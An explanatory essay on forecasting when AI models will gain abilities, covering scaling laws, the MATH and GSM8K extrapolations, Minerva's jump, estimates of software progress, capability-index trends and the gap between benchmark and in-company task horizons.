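A scaling law, the loss at which a task becomes solvable, and the growth rate of training compute can be combined to estimate when a model will manage the task. Suppose the best model today is Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.94, and the task becomes solvable at a loss of 1.86. Suppose also that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. By the original Chinchilla formula, reaching 1.86 takes ten times as much compute, so a model should manage the task in about 20 months.

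The growth of compute is also uncertain, since it depends on money, chips and electricity. Assuming a fixed rate makes the rest of the argument easier to evaluate.

### Predicting loss from smaller runs

The best-known success is GPT-4. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the company predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. It fitted this curve to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

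L = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

An accurate extrapolation over four orders of magnitude is strong evidence that loss is predictable. But OpenAI deliberately trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4. It had built its training software to behave consistently at every size because tuning such a large run by trial and error was impractical.

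Small models must also be trained well to be useful for prediction. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different combinations of training settings. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model.

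Further out, their fits to different samples of runs diverged, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. This could even change which of two transformer designs looked better. One design did better at the sizes they tested, but the other eventually overtook it if each law had its own value for the remaining loss, though not if the two laws shared a value.

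For a forecaster, the size of such errors in time matters more than their size in loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, an error of 0.01 in the loss of a Chinchilla-sized run changes the estimated compute by about 45 percent, or three months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Errors are much larger in long extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 at 300 times the largest run in the data. At the same growth rate, that is a forecast about four years ahead with a spread of two to three and a half years.

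### From loss to ability

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It did not go through loss at all. For each problem in HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, it estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. It then fitted a power law to the average logarithm:

−average of log(pass rate) = α/C^k

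If k is 0.1, using a thousand times the compute halves the left side, which raises a typical pass rate (the geometric mean) from 25 to 50 percent.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

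The 15 missing problems matter more than the error on the easy ones. The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can therefore track an ability that small models already have to some degree, but it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that none of them can solve. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as its earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

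*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The setup also mattered, as CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in several other details.

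*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 percent. It answers correctly if the other three get 25, 25 and 20 percent, but not if one of them gets 40. Forecasting the 30 percent is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

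The most encouraging recent result again leaves loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this law separately to each of 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was 2 percentage points, but it was 5.6 on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two steps add up.

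Benchmark scores can therefore be predictable, at least over short extrapolations. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of 6.7 takes about 16 months. The team also excluded results less than 5 points above guessing because they were too noisy, so this law too applies only to abilities that have already begun to appear. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of benchmark scores as a challenge, and proposed using a neural network instead of a formula.

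Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. This does not hold if the data change, which is a serious limitation when developers keep changing their data, often by adding synthetic text.

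Models with the same loss can differ in ability even when their training data is fixed. Nakamura and colleagues found such differences in mathematics among mixture-of-experts models. Changing only the learning rate (which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters) or the parameters' starting values produced a similar gap between knowledge and reasoning.

Even if a model's loss perfectly determined its abilities, predicting the loss would not be enough to forecast them. Any two models with a loss of 1.86 could do the same things, but nobody would know what those things were until someone had trained such a model.

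### The model with 10³⁵ parameters

Mathematics is the clearest example of what happens when methods change. In March 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They gave 20 problems to each of several university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent.

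The researchers trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on the problems. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9 percent. Assuming accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, they estimated that reaching 40 percent would take around 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical.

The figure is easy to reproduce. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 6.9 to 40 percent takes another 26 tenfold increases. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of 10²⁶ from four models whose parameter counts span a factor of 15.

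In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues made a similar estimate for GSM8K, which they had just created. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on its training problems and wrote that one could "naively extrapolate" from the results to estimate that a score of 80 percent would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Training it on even 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, would take 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 900 times Davidson and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4.

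Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large improvements on MATH would need new algorithms, and Cobbe and colleagues used their own estimate to argue for a different method, so neither team was predicting that AI would take that long. The extrapolations are forecasts only if one assumes that methods stay the same.

Both papers already contained evidence that this was unlikely. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had also trained on a large collection of mathematics exercises scored 5.4 percent on MATH. This was slightly higher than the 5.2 percent scored by a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on the exercises. Most of the exercises were synthetic. A program had generated about 5 million of them from 100 hand-written scripts.

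On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Their baseline models already wrote out the steps of each solution. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 percent with these steps and 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answer.

Models passed 80 percent on GSM8K within a year and a half. GPT-4 scored 92 percent in March 2023 with a chain-of-thought prompt, although OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in its pre-training data. In December, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5 percent with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, less than a millionth of the extrapolated size. The model was trained on synthetic word problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5, and a verifier chose among its answers.

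### How Minerva reached 50 percent

The big jump on MATH came on 30 June 2022, fifteen months after the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters, when *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Ordinary cleaning of web pages often destroys formulas, so the team wrote software that kept them intact.

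The table gives MATH scores in percent. The last column extends a straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest models in each row, as in the estimate from GPT-2.

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion | Parameters for 40 percent, by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 14.1 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 2 × 10¹² |
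| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 10¹¹ |

Scale alone raised PaLM's score from 1.5 to 8.8 percent. Training on the specialised data added 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting among 64 answers added another 17. The extra training took little compute, since the largest model trained on 26 billion more tokens, about 3 percent of what it had already seen.

The table can't show how much written steps contributed, because the models apparently wrote them in every row, including PaLM's. Voting also relies on these steps. When Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on GSM8K with and without them, the steps more than tripled the largest model's score.

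The improvement seems to have been real. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training data for 100 test problems and found none of them. When they changed the numbers or wording of 20 problems, accuracy did not clearly drop. They also read a sample of correct answers from the 62-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8 percent relied on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 percent at the hardest level.

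The last column shows that the estimate of 10³⁵ had little to do with mathematics being hard for language models in general. The same calculation gives an estimate 15 orders of magnitude lower for PaLM and 24 lower for Minerva with voting. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 78.4 percent on a much harder test, *MathNet* (2026), a collection of olympiad-level problems from 47 countries.

### Forecasters who could allow for new methods

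People who were free to use any evidence also missed the jump. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. The forecasters could consider past trends, how often surprises happen and what experts expected. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their central estimates for 30 June 2022 with the best published results. The table gives both in percent.

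| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, the exam-style test | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far higher than the forecasters expected and fell outside their 90 percent ranges. The forecasters had apparently expected slightly more than scale alone would bring, since extending the line through the GPT-2 models' scores gives only about 10 percent on MATH even for a model with 540 billion parameters.

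Low effort may explain part of the error, because the average payout was only about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, around $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 performance on MATH. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The size of the miss was also partly luck. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score on the due date would still have been around 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. When scores jump this suddenly, a forecast's accuracy on a single date is a poor test of whether the forecaster's general picture is right.

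Steinhardt did better the next year by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating what each might add. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The forecast was more accurate than the reasoning behind it, because he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two benchmarks are too few to show that the approach is reliable, but the approach does make the premise about methods explicit.

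Generalist forecasters in a separate tournament that summer again gave too little weight to the possibility of a new method. Their first forecasts gave only a 5 percent chance of a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024, largely because they had not noticed Minerva.

### Gains that did not arrive

Some promising methods fail, so the results on MATH do not mean that forecasters should always expect more from new methods. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that written steps would let models spend more computation on hard problems. But when they had the largest GPT-2 model write a full solution before its answer, its score on MATH fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent. They suspected that an early mistake led the model further astray.

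Training on worked solutions did help the same model, raising its score from 6.3 to 6.9 percent when it gave only an answer. A forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that solutions were useful for training but not for answering. That conclusion was wrong for larger models, but the forecaster could not have told from the GPT-2 scores at what size it would fail.

A method can also stop helping once another has provided the same benefit. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5 percent to as much as 5.6 percent. The same fine-tuning did not improve the smallest Minerva, which scored 14.1 percent before and at most 13.4 percent after. Adding PaLM's fine-tuning gain to Minerva's score would have produced too high a forecast.

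More search can also make results worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that their smaller model improved as the verifier chose among more candidate solutions, up to 400, and then declined. They think a longer search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 88 percent, and the result was 80.9. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. On the very hard problems in FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7.

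### In defence of scaling laws

None of this refutes scaling laws, because a scaling law describes what one method achieves with a given amount of compute, and Google changed both the data and how the model answers. A forecast from simple scaling gives the date by which an ability should arrive if nobody finds a better method. New methods can bring that date forward, but they give no reason to push it back. The forecast is still useful if compute predicts loss and loss predicts ability.

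The estimates for MATH and GSM8K came from fitting straight lines to accuracy, not from scaling laws for loss. Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom, it barely changes with scale, so a line fitted there makes high accuracy look almost impossible to reach. PaLM gained about 4 points on MATH for every tenfold increase in parameters, three times as much as GPT-2, though its training data also differed.

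New methods often turn out to follow laws of their own. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues to mixture-of-experts models, and Roberts and colleagues to rewritten web text. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues extended their law to repeated attempts at programming problems:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Q is now the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The last term lets the benefit of more attempts depend on training compute, and in the data, extra attempts helped more after a larger training run. The average error was 2.8 points on held-out results from larger runs or more attempts. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) treats the number of computations a model runs in parallel as another variable. Running more of them lowered the training loss, but lower loss again did not reliably bring greater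 ability. A 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 18.3 percent on HumanEval with both one and eight parallel computations.

Such laws make a new method predictable once researchers have invented it and run enough experiments to fit a curve. In 2021, nobody could have fitted a law to voting among chains of thought, because nobody had published the method. A forecaster who wants to predict, several years ahead, when an ability will appear has to allow for methods that don't exist yet and so have no fitted curve.

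A better defence is that the new methods needed large models to work well. On MATH, specialised data added 13 points to the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and 25 to that of the 540-billion-parameter model, and voting added another 11 and 17. The apparent contribution of scale depends on whether it is counted before or after these methods, since going from 8 to 540 billion parameters adds 7 points without them and 25 with them. Dividing the credit between scale and methods is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a forecaster who had ignored scale would also have failed to predict Minerva's results.

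This defence is weaker for later models, because a small model can learn from a stronger one. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *TinyGSM* scored 68.2 percent on GSM8K without its verifier, higher than the largest Minerva model's score with one answer per problem. But its training problems all came from GPT-3.5, so somebody had to train a more capable model first.

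## Forecasting when methods change

Forecasters can allow for new techniques without predicting what they will be. They do this in three main ways, each with its own assumptions.

| Approach | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yearly rate of software progress to the growth of compute | Better methods cut the compute needed by about the same factor every year, whatever the size of the run | Estimates of the rate differ more than tenfold |
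| Extend the trend of a capability index | Compute, data and new methods keep arriving at about the pace of the years in the fit | The trend can change slope |
| Give explicit chances to sudden jumps | Future jumps resemble past ones in frequency and size | There are very few past jumps |

### A yearly rate of software progress

Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, thanks to better algorithms and data. Forecasters multiply it by the yearly growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A task that needs ten times the compute of today's best model is then 11 months away, compared with 20 months from compute growth alone. If software progress is tenfold, the task is about 7 months away.

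The most widely used figure, threefold a year, comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which focuses on pre-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold. It first puts models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Then it measures how much extra compute raises capability within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same algorithms and data, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. Whatever improvement compute can't explain in the most capable models of each period counts as software progress:

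yearly gain = exp(Δb / k)

Let k be the rise in capability when the natural logarithm of compute goes up by 1, and Δb the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute. The gain is exp(Δb/k), which is about 6 with k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297. Because k is the divisor in the exponent, small errors in k change the gain a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of about 4 and the Llama 3.1 family about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

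The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. For each of several capability levels, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgement, falls about 60-fold a year.

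These figures measure the cost of repeating what another model has already done, so a rate of 60 would be a poor choice for forecasting the most capable models. Even for catching up, the author expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Ho reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in 2026 and settled on tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. This estimate covers all training compute, including reinforcement learning. Ho reached it by judgement rather than by formula, and admits that the numbers might change from one day to the next. Few models have both a known training compute and scores that are comparable across years. Some estimates also wrongly assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower one of Ho's estimates by a factor of up to nine.

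Ho still thinks several-fold progress per year is likely, because quite different approaches support that estimate. One check compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute but scores much higher on MMLU. That comparison implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

The difference between 3 and 10 compounds. The table projects three years ahead, with training compute growing fourfold a year in both cases. The last row converts effective compute into capability using the value of k above.

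| Over three years | Software progress of 3 times a year | Software progress of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 64 | 64 |
| Fall in compute needed for a given capability | 27 | 1,000 |
| Growth of effective compute | 1,728 | 64,000 |
| Rise in capability | 1.25 | 1.86 |

The two projections of effective compute differ by a factor of 37, or about two and a half years of compute growth. They differ by 0.6 in capability, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Across Ho's 80 percent range, three years of software progress would multiply effective compute by anywhere from 8 to 125,000.

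### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying software progress by compute growth works if the two are independent. They aren't independent for techniques whose benefits depend on scale, because part of the measured software progress came from compute growth.

Forecasters make an error if they measure a gain against an old method and then apply it to a new method's scaling curve. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, tenfold compute multiplies the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 2.4, so a tenfold larger transformer run is equivalent to using 24 times as much LSTM compute. On the LSTM's curve, 24 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 19 percent, the same improvement that ten times the compute gives on the transformer's steeper curve. A forecaster who applies the factor of 24 to the transformer's curve would predict a 26 percent reduction, which is too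 high because that curve already includes the growing lead.

The other error appears when compute growth changes. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year and measured software progress has been threefold, but a factor of 1.5 of that progress came from running old techniques at larger scale. As long as compute keeps growing at that pace, the forecaster gets the combined twelvefold gain right, despite attributing too much of it to new inventions. If compute stops growing, a forecaster who keeps the threefold rate predicts a 27-fold gain over three years, when the remaining twofold rate would give only an 8-fold gain. The method is therefore least reliable for predicting what happens if compute growth slows down or speeds up, which is what people most often want to use it for.

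### Extending a capability index

A forecaster can avoid dividing progress between compute and methods by extending the trend in what models can do. The difficulty is that most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score close to 100 percent. The Rosetta Stone paper joins them together with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can place an easy test from 2020 and a hard one from 2025 on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with different units.

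Capability at the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The paper extended this trend to October 2028 and got about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To interpret this number, the paper converted it into METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The result was 17 weeks of human work.

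Such an extrapolation doesn't hold methods fixed. It assumes that new methods will arrive about as often, and help about as much, as they did in the years behind the fit. The same paper tested what happens when they don't. A line fitted up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year, in which every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. (The team deliberately chose the worst starting date.)

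Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this break more closely by fitting eight curves to each of four metrics. The metrics are ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

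The researchers compare the curves on data not used to fit them. They fit each curve to the early results, measure its errors on later ones, add one more observation to the early set, and repeat. Their main criterion is the error over the next six months. This is a better test than a curve's fit to all the data, because a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still forecast badly.

On ECI, time horizons and mathematics, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of these metrics, so it is unclear exactly how fast progress has become. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no acceleration.

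WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The acceleration may therefore be real but narrower than the headline suggests. Epoch AI also points out that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes.

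The two lines describe the break well, but nobody could have drawn the second before reasoning models existed. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar problem with a more recent trend. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she forecast that the longest at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that less than two months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, and her forecast seemed much too conservative. However, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

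### One speed-up per company

The frontier trend combines several companies' models, so it can obscure changes at individual companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist examined each company's trend separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's stayed the same until it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its break. The frontier followed OpenAI after the first break and Anthropic after the second, so the two doublings did not compound to make frontier progress four times as fast.

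On this reading, both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so this reading holds only if the speed-up came from scaling up reinforcement learning rather than from first using it.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR instead concluded that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities. The same article reports METR's estimate that these capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders have not seen. It states that Anthropic redacted most of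 the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public data are not enough to choose between the two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter replotted the index scores of Anthropic's models and found that they also fit a jump with the larger Mythos models followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pre-training loss, which METR reported had recently begun to improve faster. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, steady research can look like an acceleration when its results all arrive in one model.

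The explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused both breaks, the two companies have already had their speed-up, and a third company that goes through the same change may only catch up. Another acceleration of the frontier would need a new cause. If AI research assistance caused the second break, better assistants should bring further accelerations without any new technique. The post-2024 slope on the Rosetta Stone scale was 0.69 units a year. Three more years at that slope would add 2.1 units, or 3.1 if the slope doubled again halfway through.

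So far there is little sign of a further change. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic has reported an index score of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Another commenter calculated that the pace of Anthropic's recent Opus models would have led to a score of about 185 by mid-November, so the new score is close to the existing fast trend.

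Even a careful method for spotting accelerations gives many false alarms. When the Rosetta Stone team simulated progress with no acceleration, their detector still flagged an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months at realistic noise levels. A new break in the index is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence, but it is weak evidence by itself.

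### Explicit chances of a jump

Forecasters who expect breaks can include them in the forecast as an explicit probability. Suppose each year has a 20 percent chance of a jump worth one extra year of ordinary progress. Over three years, jumps add an average of 0.6 years of progress. That average can't actually occur, because there is a 51 percent chance of no jump at all, and any jump adds at least a full year. Forecasting a slightly higher yearly rate instead would hide the difference between these two cases.

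There is very little historical data on which to base the 20 percent figure. Suppose a forecaster counts two jumps in six years, Minerva's in mathematics in 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If jumps happen at random at a constant rate, the best estimate is one every three years, which gives a 63 percent chance of at least one in the next three. But the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one jump in about 25 years to 1.2 a year, so the three-year chance could be anything from 11 to 97 percent.

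Which events to count is also a matter of opinion. Minerva's jump was on one subject, and reasoning models produced no visible jump on WeirdML. The central estimate is 63 percent if Anthropic's break in 2025 is treated as a late copy of OpenAI's, and 78 percent if it is counted as a third event. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because companies now run far more experiments than in 2020 and the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

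People remember the techniques that worked, which makes jumps look more predictable than they were. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Companies did scale it up, but no very large jump followed. Progress was somewhat faster than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with a long-run average of around 210 days.

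A forecaster also has to remove past jumps from the baseline before adding new ones. The yearly rates of software progress and the slope of the index already include some of the gains from earlier breakthroughs. Reasoning models made the trend steeper, so adding the chance of another jump of that size would count part of the gain twice. I would still use explicit probabilities for decisions that depend on the worst case, but mostly as scenarios, because there is so little evidence for the probabilities.

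### Benchmarks against work inside the companies

All three approaches usually measure ability with benchmarks, but a model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI with AI companies' data on how their own researchers use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam gets a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

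The companies' documents describe limited agents. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Google's safety report on its *Gemini 4 Argon* model (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

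OpenAI published newer figures in a second *Research acceleration* report in November. The first two rows below show the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations from those figures. They assume that success follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length, and they treat each task as having the middle length of its group, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

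| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80 percent horizon hardly grew in seven months, and its October value is close to Naam's figure. But the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months. That is within the range of the benchmark trend, which was one doubling every seven months since 2019 in METR's 2025 paper and nearer one every four months in later data. Naam is right that agents are far less reliable at work than on benchmarks, but the claim that they are also improving much more slowly at work depends on using the 80 percent horizon.

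The two thresholds differ so much because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents probably fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or missing background. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible as stated, no agent could reach 80 percent at any length. This is one of three objections that Naam answers in an addendum. The others are that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison.

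OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. Success rates understate progress if people delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if people learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

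METR has begun to address the problem by updating its benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the updated evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

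A forecaster can correct for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work by adding a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months if horizons double every four months and almost three years if they double every seven months. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam finds at 80 percent reliability, no fixed delay is enough, and the forecaster needs a trend measured on real work. OpenAI's comparable figures so far cover only seven months.
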